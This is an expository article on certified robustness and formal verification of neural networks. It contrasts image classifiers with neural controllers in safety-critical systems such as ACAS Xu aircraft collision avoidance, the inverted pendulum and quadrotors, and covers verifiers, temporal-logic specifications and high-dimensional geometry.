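# Certified robustness beyond images: control, robotics and other safety-critical systems

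## Background: certified classifiers and controlled machines

In machine learning, certified robustness means proving that a neural network's output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a label. Neural networks can also control drones, vehicles and parts of the power grid, where a wrong output has physical consequences, and engineers want the same kind of proof there. Control engineering, the discipline that designs controllers for such systems, has its own notions of robustness, which do not always match the one used in machine learning.

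### Adversarial examples and certificates

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier return a wrong label of their choosing. The exact search is too hard in general, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. For every network and sample they studied, they found an altered image that the network mislabelled but a person could hardly tell from the original. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered copy "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples.

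Testing a classifier with random noise reveals little of this weakness. Szegedy and colleagues added enough noise to pictures of handwritten digits to make them barely readable, and the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Crafted changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the problem to the largely linear behaviour of the networks, and used this explanation to derive a fast way of producing adversarial examples. A procedure that searches for such examples is called an attack. Many attacks and defences followed over the next decade, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) briefly reviews them.

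A proof that no adversarial example exists must specify which changes to the input it covers. The usual perturbation set is an ℓp ball, which contains every input x within a radius ε of a given input x₀, where p determines how distance is measured. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. The choice of p matters a good deal for images. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 lets every pixel value change by up to 0.03 at once. An ℓ2 radius of 0.03, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, lets each value change by only about 0.0005.

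A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Let s_y(x) be the score of the correct label y and s_j(x) the score of another label j. A robustness certificate at x₀ is a checkable proof that, for every j, the smallest value of s_y(x) − s_j(x) over the whole ball around x₀ is above zero. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, sets out the problem in this form. If the proof is right, no attack that stays inside the ball can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Surviving the known attacks is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that certain searches found nothing. Li and colleagues note that attackers can often adapt to a defence tested only in this way. The certificate applies only inside the ball, so it does not cover a rotated copy of the picture or a second photograph of the same animal.

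This scheme is not limited to images. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) give the general form of the claim, which is that every input satisfying a precondition leads to an output satisfying a postcondition. A requirement written as a mathematical condition in this way is called a specification. For the classifier, the precondition is "x lies in the ball" and the postcondition is "the label is y".

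### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification. It is sound if it never accepts a specification that doesn't hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves each specification or finds a counterexample, which is an input that violates it.

Two entries in the field's annual competition illustrate the terms. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that first searches for a counterexample and then computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output. It returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose to decide. Its method is sound in principle but incomplete. Another entry, SobolBox, estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, and may report that a specification holds when the estimated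 range contains no violation. Its developer describes such results as unsound because the true range can be wider than the estimate. The competition's scoring reflects how seriously the field takes this distinction: a correct result earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong result loses 150.

Complete verification is NP-complete for the common ReLU networks, whose units pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Every known complete method therefore takes a very long time in the worst case, so much practical work accepts some "unknown" results.

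Classifier research usually reports certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and that the verifier can prove keep that label throughout the perturbation ball. Suppose a network is right on 80 of 100 test images, an attack finds adversarial examples for 25 of those 80, and a sound verifier certifies 40. The certified accuracy is 40%. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, and only a better attack or a tighter verifier can narrow that range.

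### A machine in a loop

The inverted pendulum, the standard small example in control, is a rod that stands on a hinge, with a motor at the hinge to keep it upright. The rod and motor, or the equations that describe them, are called the plant. The plant's state at any moment consists of two numbers, the rod's angle from upright and its angular speed. A controller takes the state as input and returns a motor command. Disturbances are influences that the controller does not determine, such as gusts of wind that push the rod and possible sensor errors in measuring the angle. In a closed loop, the plant and controller are connected so that each command changes the state the controller receives next.

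In symbols:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), w(k))

Here k counts time steps and x(k) is the state at step k. The controller π is a neural network, and π(x(k)) is its command. The plant's law of motion, f, gives the next state from the current state, the command and the disturbance w(k). If the sensor reading is wrong, the controller computes its command from the true state plus an error, instead of from x(k) alone.

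For a weight on a light rod one metre long, and for small angles, the law of motion is short enough to write out. Let θ be the angle, v the angular speed, u the command and h the length of a time step in seconds, with u and w measured by the angular acceleration they cause:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + h·v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + h·(10·θ(k) + u(k) + w(k))

The 10 is gravity divided by the length of the rod, rounded. It is positive because gravity pulls a leaning rod further over, so any small lean grows without a controller.

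### How large the inputs are

The pendulum's controller has two inputs. A network for aircraft collision avoidance, long a standard test for verifiers, has five. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has six state variables if it moves only in a vertical plane and twelve if it moves in three dimensions: three coordinates, three angles, and the rate at which each changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. The parameter counts in the table come from the benchmark descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected.

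| Network | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum controller | 2 | the designer's choice |
| Two-level lattice benchmark | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 |
| Planar quadrotor benchmark | 6 | 275 |
| Quadrotor controller, three dimensions | 12 | the designer's choice |
| Small-image classifier (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| Photograph classifier (VGGNet-16) | 150,528 | 138 million |

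In this field, "low-dimensional" refers to the network's input and the plant's state, not the number of weights. For example, the networks in the lattice benchmark have two inputs, as the pendulum's controller does, but the largest has far more parameters than the small-image classifiers.

### Two differences that matter

In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, Everett (2021) distinguishes classifiers from controllers by the effects of their errors. A wrong label has immediate consequences but doesn't affect the next input, whereas a wrong action changes the system's state and therefore everything that follows. Everett also notes that a verifier can attach a warning to a label that is sensitive to small changes, but a warning isn't enough for a controller, which must still issue a command at every step.

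Feedback can amplify a small sensor error in the pendulum. Suppose the angle sensor always reads one degree too high, and the controller's command is −20 times the measured angle, plus a term that damps the motion. In the simplified model above, the rod settles two degrees from upright. With a factor of 11 instead of 20, it settles eleven degrees from upright, and with a factor of 10 or less, it falls. The controller with the factor of 11 is less sensitive than the one with 20, because one degree of sensor error changes its command by less. A classifier researcher who looked at the network alone would probably rate it as more robust. A bound on how far the command can move therefore doesn't by itself limit how far the rod ends up from upright, so a proof about the machine has to include the plant as well.

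The other difference is that an image is a recording of the world, while a state is a measured quantity. Checking a small ball around an image is reasonable because a change too slight to see should not alter what the picture shows, but the ball has no simple relation to the disturbances that cameras encounter, such as fog, glare or a tilted mount. For the pendulum, the set can come from the sensor. If the instrument is accurate to half a degree, the interval to check is half a degree either way. A single radius makes little sense when one coordinate is in degrees and another in degrees per second, so Everett gives each coordinate its own allowed deviation, which is zero for a coordinate known exactly. The advantage weakens when the state is an estimate from several imperfect sensors, and it largely disappears when the controller works directly from a camera.

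### How the methods moved into control

Neural networks in control go back to the 1960s, and control engineers had their own tools for closed-loop safety before the recent verification methods appeared. Some of these tools compute reachable sets, the states that a closed loop can reach from given starting states, but they mostly lacked a way to handle a modern network inside the loop. To address this gap, Everett's tutorial takes methods that began largely in computer vision and machine learning, where researchers had studied networks in isolation, and extends them to what he calls neural feedback loops. The main step is to replace the network, over a limited region, with simple upper and lower bounds on its output, and to combine these bounds with the equations of the plant. His worked derivation uses a linear plant, and he leaves high-dimensional, strongly nonlinear and highly uncertain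 plants as open problems.

Control systems have also provided test cases for neural network verifiers since early on. *Reluplex* (2017) presents an early verifier for ReLU networks and reports tests on the aircraft collision-avoidance system's prototype networks, which were an order of magnitude larger than those earlier methods could analyse. In the 2026 competition, 186 of the test problems used the same networks.

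Neural network verifiers can now check much more than the network itself. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines the controller, the plant and a candidate proof of stability into one calculation for the verifier α,β-CROWN. The calculation may include sines, products and divisions as well as network layers. Many questions in control then reduce to whether a single expression keeps the same sign throughout a region of states. The verifier first looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it uses bound propagation, which carries guaranteed limits through the calculation one operation at a time. Where the limits are too loose, it divides the region and tries again on the pieces, processing thousands at a time on a graphics processor. If time runs out before the verifier settles the question, the result is inconclusive.

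Li and colleagues claim that this scales much better than the general-purpose solvers control researchers had used before. Several of them develop the verifier, so the claim needs independent support. Some comes from the 2026 competition, whose organisers ran every tool themselves and ranked α,β-CROWN first. But that ranking is based mostly on tests of networks in isolation. The two benchmarks for stability and safety certificates of controlled systems contributed 92 of the 3,618 test problems, and neither involved a plant with more than six state variables.

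## What can be stated as a formal requirement

A verifier can't start without a specification, and someone has to write it. For a controller this is often easier than for an image classifier. The argument runs as follows:

1. A specification needs a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, both written in the system's own variables.
2. A controller's variables are physical quantities with units, such as a distance in feet or an angle in radians, so a person knows what each value means.
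3. Many hazards are regions in the space of those quantities.
4. An engineer can therefore write down the hazard itself, as a set of inequalities.

Statement 1 only restates the general form of a specification. Classifiers and controllers share this form but differ in which requirements a person can write in it. *SpecRepair* (2021), which presents a method for repairing networks that violate their specifications, sets a lower and an upper limit on each input. Both an ℓ∞ ball around an image and a range of distances and angles fit this format.

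A near mid-air collision is a clear example of a hazard that can be defined as a region. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of a friendly competition for tools that verify machines with neural controllers. One of the competition's benchmarks defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft being less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. A pilot who knows nothing about neural networks can judge whether those two inequalities describe the danger.

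### Why images need a stand-in

A single pixel value in a street photograph has no fixed meaning. A brightness of 0.7 at one position can belong to a coat, a wall or the sky. To specify a pedestrian detector formally, an engineer would need a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the picture contains a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it instead of the network. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), call a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write when the network imitates human perception.

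In place of a formal definition of a pedestrian, verification uses an ℓp ball around a labelled picture. The concept of a pedestrian enters only through the label that a person gave to that picture. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this approach "data-as-specification" and points out that every verification method built on it has the same limitation, whatever its algorithm. Even ten thousand such balls will almost certainly not contain the next photograph the camera takes, because a pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes many pixels by large amounts.

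One repair is global robustness, for which Seshia and colleagues give a formula. It requires the label to stay constant around every possible picture, labelled or not, which, taken literally, is too strong for any useful classifier. When a picture of a pedestrian is gradually blended into a picture of an empty road, the label has to change somewhere along the way, and the two neighbouring pictures on either side of that change violate the requirement.

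Researchers have proposed other ways to get meaning into the specification:

- Seshia and colleagues suggest describing a scene by features such as the positions of cars and cyclists, and letting a rendering procedure turn each description into a picture. The network must then give similar outputs for similar scenes. This restores variables with meanings, but a proof would cover only the pictures that the procedure can draw.
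- *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network as part of the specification. If the second network recognises a stop sign, for example, the driving network must brake. The paper suggests that regulators or testing bodies could supply such reference networks. A sign that the reference network misses falls outside the requirement.
- *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* replaces the ball with all inputs that switch the same selected neurons on and off. These sets can reach further than a ball, but they depend on the internal workings of the network under test.

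Even when the output has a physical meaning, the input set can still be a stand-in for real inputs. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies a network that marks points on an object in a photograph, such as a parked aeroplane. The output condition limits how far the network may misplace all the points taken together. The input set consists of one seed picture, some altered copies of it, and every blend of these.

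### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises an aircraft, the ownship, on how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first computed the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified avionics hardware. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. This description of the design follows *Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues.

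Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them determine which network is used: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. This gives 5 × 9 = 45 networks. The other five are the inputs to each network. The ranges below come from the broadest property that Katz and colleagues tested.

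| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Each network scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests can't rule out a wrong advisory in situations between those tested.

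One of the ten properties concerns an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the ownship:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

In this region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in about eight hours altogether.

Another concerns an intruder behind and to the right, flying in almost the same direction, when the previous advisory was "weak left" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 100 seconds:

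0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200

The lowest score must belong to "weak left" or "clear of conflict". After about eleven hours, Reluplex found an encounter that violated this requirement. The network disagreed with the lookup table there, as simulations had already suggested, and the plan was to retrain the network.

| Required behaviour | Networks | Outcome |
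|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved |
| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved |
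| Intruder far away, no earlier warning: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | undecided |
| Large vertical separation, after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated |
| Intruder nearby, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved |
| Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |

Katz and colleagues also ran the robustness test used for classifiers on one of these networks, with ℓ∞ balls around five arbitrary encounters. At one encounter, the advisory stayed the same everywhere within a radius of 0.025 but changed somewhere within 0.05. It is hard to say whether that is bad, because the correct advisory also has to change somewhere. Unlike the requirement about the approaching intruder, this test needs a choice of radius, and the paper concludes that acceptable radii would have to be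 set separately for each point.

### How Reluplex settles a question

Reluplex searches for a violation. The user supplies the input limits and the opposite of the desired property. To check that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score, for example, the user specifies that it does. If no input satisfies all of these constraints, the property holds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard file format that still works this way, with each file defining what would count as a counterexample.

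Apart from its ReLU units, the network is a set of linear equations, and the simplex method can decide whether linear equations with limits on their variables have a solution. A ReLU unit isn't linear, but it is always either active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning zero. Trying every combination for 300 units might take 2³⁰⁰ separate runs of the simplex method. Reluplex postpones the choice between active and inactive by giving each unit separate input and output variables, whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU function.

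For example, the procedure can check whether a small network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives an output between 0.5 and 1 for some x between 0 and 1.

1. All variables start at zero. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two units, so the algorithm raises the output of the first unit to 0.5 as well.
3. That unit now returns 0.5 for an input of 0, which no ReLU does. The algorithm raises its input to 0.5.
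4. The unit's input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and correctly returns 0.

Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 answers the question without any splitting into cases. On the ACAS Xu networks, the algorithm split a problem into cases, with a unit either active or inactive, only after it had repaired that unit five times. It also kept tightening the limits on each variable, and after splits on about a tenth of the units, these limits often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

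This made a large difference in 2017. Reluplex answered all eight simple questions in a test on two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. The commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three, and none of four general-purpose logic solvers answered more than two. Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers and monitored the rounding error, but according to the paper, this doesn't guarantee soundness. Most tools in recent competitions rely on bound propagation or related methods instead.

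### Requirements over time

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision. A hazard in a closed loop usually develops over many steps, so the specification has to cover a whole trajectory and account for the system's environment. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) divides a typical verification problem into three parts: the system, its environment, and the specification it must satisfy there. For the inverted pendulum, the specification might concern the rod's angle, and the environment would include the wind.

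Most such requirements combine a few patterns. "Always" means that the machine must stay inside a region. In one of the ARCH benchmarks, for example, all four state variables of a cart with a rotating weight must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. "Eventually" means that the machine must reach a region at some point. For example, a simple model of a car must enter a small box of positions, headings and speeds within 10 seconds. "Reach while avoiding" means that the machine must reach its target without entering a forbidden region on the way.

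Signal temporal logic, or STL, gives these patterns an exact form. Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced a temporal logic for signals that change continuously, and STL grew out of it. A formula starts from inequalities such as |x| < 6 and joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators that carry a time interval: G for always, F for eventually, U for until. In a later paper on monitoring, Maler and Ničković give a typical engineering requirement. The size of a signal x must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger switches on, the size must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The second part becomes

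G ( trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1 )

A yes or no is often too little information, since it doesn't separate a narrow escape from a comfortable margin. Jeannin, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*, credit Fainekos and Pappas, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, with the modern idea of giving each formula a numerical score. A positive score means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it doesn't. The rules, as *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) sets them out, use little more than minimum and maximum:

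- An inequality scores its margin, so |θ| < 10 scores 10 − |θ|.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller score, and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score in its interval, and "eventually" the largest.
- For "A until B", take each moment in the interval, find the smaller of B's score at that moment and A's lowest score up to then, and keep the largest result.

Suppose the pendulum's rod must always stay within 10 degrees of upright and must eventually come within 2 degrees. A simulation gives five angles:

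| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle (degrees) | 6 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Margin to 10 degrees | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Margin to 2 degrees | −4 | −6 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

"Always within 10" scores the smallest number in its row, 2, and "eventually within 2" scores the largest in its row, 1. The requirement joins them with "and", so it takes the lower of the two scores, 1. "Within 10 until within 2", a reach-while-avoiding requirement, also scores 1. The two requirements differ if the rod swings out to 12 degrees at a sixth step. The "always" requirement then drops to −2, while the "until" requirement still scores 1, because the rod only had to stay within 10 degrees until it reached its target. An engineer who wants the rod to stay up after that has to include it in the formula.

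The score of 1 means that the trajectory still satisfies the requirement if every angle changes by less than one degree. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) gives the general result that the score is never larger than the smallest change in the signal that would alter the verdict, but it can be smaller. For example, "the angle is above 0 or below 5" scores only 4 at an angle of 1, even though it holds for every angle and no change could violate it.

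The minimum and maximum can also compare quantities in different units. If one condition limits the angle and another the angular speed, "and" compares degrees with degrees per second, so the result depends on how the engineer scales them. The score is also computed for a single trajectory, but a certificate has to show that the score stays positive for every starting state and every allowed disturbance.

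*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) extends the scoring to a richer logic whose formulas can contain variables, and uses a stabilisation requirement as its example.

### Harder cases

A safe-distance rule for cars can be stated formally. Seshia and colleagues use STL to require that, whenever a car with an automatic emergency brake is moving, its distance to surrounding objects exceeds a fixed value Δ. In the ARCH-COMP26 cruise-control benchmark, the required distance grows with speed. The gap must be at least 10 + 1.4·v metres, where v is the speed of the car behind in metres per second, so at 30 metres per second it must be at least 52 metres. The tool must show that the rule holds for five seconds after the lead car starts to brake.

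The constants in such a rule depend on assumptions about braking and reaction time. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car starts braking one second later. If the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 49 metres to avoid a collision. If it can manage only 5, it needs about 64 metres, and a controller that follows a rule requiring exactly 49 will crash. The form of the requirement is easy to write, but its constants have to come from measurements of real cars.

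The distance in the rule is also the true distance. The rule is just as easy to write when a camera estimates that distance, but it doesn't determine what the camera's network should return for a given picture. Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from requirements on the whole vehicle, but they describe these constraints as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, rather than as a specification of the network. Requirements are therefore easy to state formally for the machine as a whole and for a control network whose inputs are physical quantities, but not for a perception network inside the same machine.

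"Drive comfortably" has no agreed boundary in state space, but an engineer can limit acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). These limits are stand-ins for comfort, as the ball is for the presence of a pedestrian, but they are better ones because passengers can ride in a car at the limit and report whether they mind. The limits conflict with the safe-distance requirement when the car has to make an emergency stop, so the specification has to rank the two, for instance by applying the comfort limits only while the gap is ample.

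In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward is often the only statement of the goal. Lecture slides by Seshia give the example of a reward of 1 for each step in which the system is upright. Over 100 steps, a total of 100 means the system was always upright. A total of 95 is nearly as high, but the system may have fallen over in the last five steps. With a reward this simple, the designer can ignore the total and verify that the system stays upright. If the reward is itself a network trained on people's judgements, there may be no such condition to extract. A verifier can still work on a formal requirement such as "the learned reward stays above 0.8", but the proof is useful only to the extent that the learned reward reflects what people want.

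For a robot that grasps unfamiliar objects, success is fairly easy to define: the object is ten centimetres above the table and stays in the gripper for five seconds. Rules for the arm's path are also easy to define. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) scores trajectories with STL, and in its example a path that satisfies the requirement scores 0.1, while one that enters a forbidden region scores −0.05. The engineer lacks a formal input set, because no list of ranges covers the shape, weight and friction of every object the robot may meet. A proof could cover boxes and cylinders of up to a kilogram, but it would not apply to a wet towel.

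### Requirements that are partial or wrong

Even where an engineer can write the hazard down, the result may be incomplete or mistaken. ACAS Xu offers an example of each.

The property that failed on 35 of 36 networks stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. After the counterexamples were found, the networks' behaviour was judged acceptable. The requirement had not accounted for the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which can lead them to keep advising a turn after an earlier warning even when the intruder is far away.

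The property about an approaching intruder holds for every network tested, but it only rules out a false all-clear in the region it covers. In that region, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the remaining 1,800 feet in under a second. Even a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees in that time. If the aircraft are already at the same altitude, the warning comes too late to help. None of the ten properties requires that the aircraft miss each other. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work, and Sheikhi and Bak later published benchmarks for the ACAS Xu networks.

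Such problems are common outside aviation too. *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues, explains that engineers find requirements on signals hard to express because a signal has many features a requirement could refer to, and specification languages differ widely in which of them they can capture.

Mistakes in a requirement are comparatively easy to find when it is written in physical units. Each counterexample to an ACAS Xu property is an encounter with distances, headings and speeds, so an expert can decide whether the network or the requirement is at fault. This favours control less clearly than it might appear to, because a person can also look at a slightly altered photograph and confirm that the label should have stayed the same. Within a small radius, the image specification is probably wrong less often than many control specifications,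 but it covers little.

A partial specification still rules out some failures, such as a network declaring a head-on encounter clear, and engineers can add further properties as they think of them. But it is hard to know when to stop. Seshia and colleagues suggested using specifications to measure how thoroughly a test suite covers a network's behaviour, but noted that it was still unclear what such coverage should mean. The competitions don't give anyone an incentive to work this out. VNN-COMP awards points for settling a specification correctly, whether or not it was worth settling, and ARCH-COMP26 reused the previous year's twelve benchmarks.

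Some researchers try to automate the writing of specifications. *AutoSpec* (2024) argues that the need to write specifications by hand limits verification, and presents a system that generates and evaluates them from data. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives them from existing algorithms that experts trust. Its tool, SpecTRA, records how these algorithms behave, groups similar observations, and turns the common behaviour into requirements for a network meant to do the same job. For networks that choose video quality or regulate internet traffic, the resulting specifications exposed previously unknown vulnerabilities.

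ACAS Xu's lookup table was a trusted reference of this kind, and the failed property about "weak left" exposed a disagreement with it. But any errors in a reference carry over into the specification. A specification based on a reference can also count improvements as faults. The table stores advice only for a grid of encounters, and Katz and colleagues note that the networks, which vary continuously between the grid points, sometimes outperform the table.

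## Why few input dimensions make certification easier

The expectation that a controller is easier to certify than an image classifier, because it has far fewer inputs, often combines three separate claims. The search claim is that a verifier has fewer combinations of inputs to work through. The geometric claim is that in spaces with thousands of dimensions, almost every point lies close to the boundary of any large set. The norm claim is that a limit on the total change to an input vector leaves more room for each coordinate when there are few of them. For controllers, the search claim holds up best and the norm claim needs the most correction.

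### Search

A verifier that divides an undecided region into smaller boxes needs far more boxes when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of d inputs once gives 2ᵈ boxes. One halving is often not enough, so the table also gives the count after five halvings, when each box is 1/32 as wide as the original range.

| Network | Inputs | Boxes after one halving | Boxes after five halvings |
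|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum controller | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 32 | 34 million |
| Quadrotor controller, three dimensions | 12 | 4,096 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Small-image classifier | 3,072 | about 10⁹²⁵ | about 10⁴⁶²⁴ |

A graphics processor can check 34 million boxes for a small network. At a million boxes a second, the quadrotor's boxes would take about 36,000 years. Twelve inputs are therefore too many, unless the verifier can settle most of the space with larger boxes. Even for ACAS Xu, after five halvings each box still spans 1,900 feet of distance to the intruder.

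In practice, verifiers use branch and bound to choose where to cut, and rarely need all these boxes. They can also split on whether a hidden unit is active, as Reluplex did. The number of those cases depends on the size of the network rather than the number of inputs, which is one reason Reluplex needed hours for networks with only five inputs. Splitting on hidden units is usually the only practical option for an image classifier, while a small controller can be verified by splitting on either inputs or hidden units. Low dimension matters even more for methods that store a value at every point of a grid over the state space.

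Some methods for controllers work only when there are few inputs. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) evaluated nine methods of training or running learned controllers. One of them, CARRL, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the value of each action and takes the action with the highest bound. *CROP* tested CARRL on a balancing task with 4 inputs and a motorway driving task with 25, but not on video games, because CARRL's bounds are usable only when there are few inputs.

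### Geometry

If a point is picked at random on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. With 3,072 dimensions, that is about 0.018, so nearly every point lies very close to the equator, the set where the first coordinate is zero. If a classifier gives the two halves on either side of the equator different labels, a small change to nearly any input can switch its label. With five dimensions, a typical coordinate is about 0.45, and many points are far from the equator.

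A differently shaped boundary doesn't help. By the isoperimetric inequality, if a set covers at least half of the sphere, the region within a given distance of it is at least as large as the same region around a half sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turn this into a theorem about classifiers. Take a label that covers at most half of the sphere, and a class of inputs that is nowhere more than V times as dense as an even spread over the whole sphere. A random input from this class is either mislabelled or within a distance ε of a differently labelled point, with probability at least

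1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here ε is the distance along the surface. Suppose the class fills half of the sphere evenly, so V = 2, and ε = 0.1. With 3,072 dimensions, the exponential is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and fewer than 3 inputs in 10 million escape. With five dimensions, the exponential is 0.98 and the lower bound on the probability is negative, so the theorem gives no information. Raising the bound to 99% in five dimensions takes an ε of 1.55, which is nearly a quarter turn round the sphere, and every point in a half sphere is already within a quarter turn of the other half.

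Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500-dimensional space. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack confined to the spheres still found errors, on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

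Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit for any model. If the model correctly labels a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. At 99% accuracy, the limit is about 0.04 in 3,072 dimensions and about 1, the radius of the inner sphere, in five. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to this limit. On such data, a network's errors can be much further away only if there are far fewer of them. Even in 500 dimensions, one of the designs, whose hidden units square their inputs, learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors in the ReLU network, though some may exist.

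Natural images must occupy a tiny part of pixel space, because almost every random array of pixel values looks like static. In the theorem, V is then enormous and can cancel the exponential. Shafahi and colleagues examine the effect of the number of inputs by enlarging pictures of handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. This multiplies the number of inputs by b², but they prove that the enlarged digits are fundamentally no easier to attack than the originals if the allowed change grows with the size of the picture. They also find that classifiers for colour photographs with 3,072 inputs are far more vulnerable than classifiers for digits enlarged to 3,136 inputs, even after training on adversarial examples. They conclude that the complexity of the data matters more than the number of inputs.

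The choice of distance weakens the result further. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for Euclidean distance on the cube of pixel values between 0 and 1. Its guarantee is much weaker for the ℓ∞ distance, which many attacks use, and they give evidence that this isn't just a flaw in their proof.

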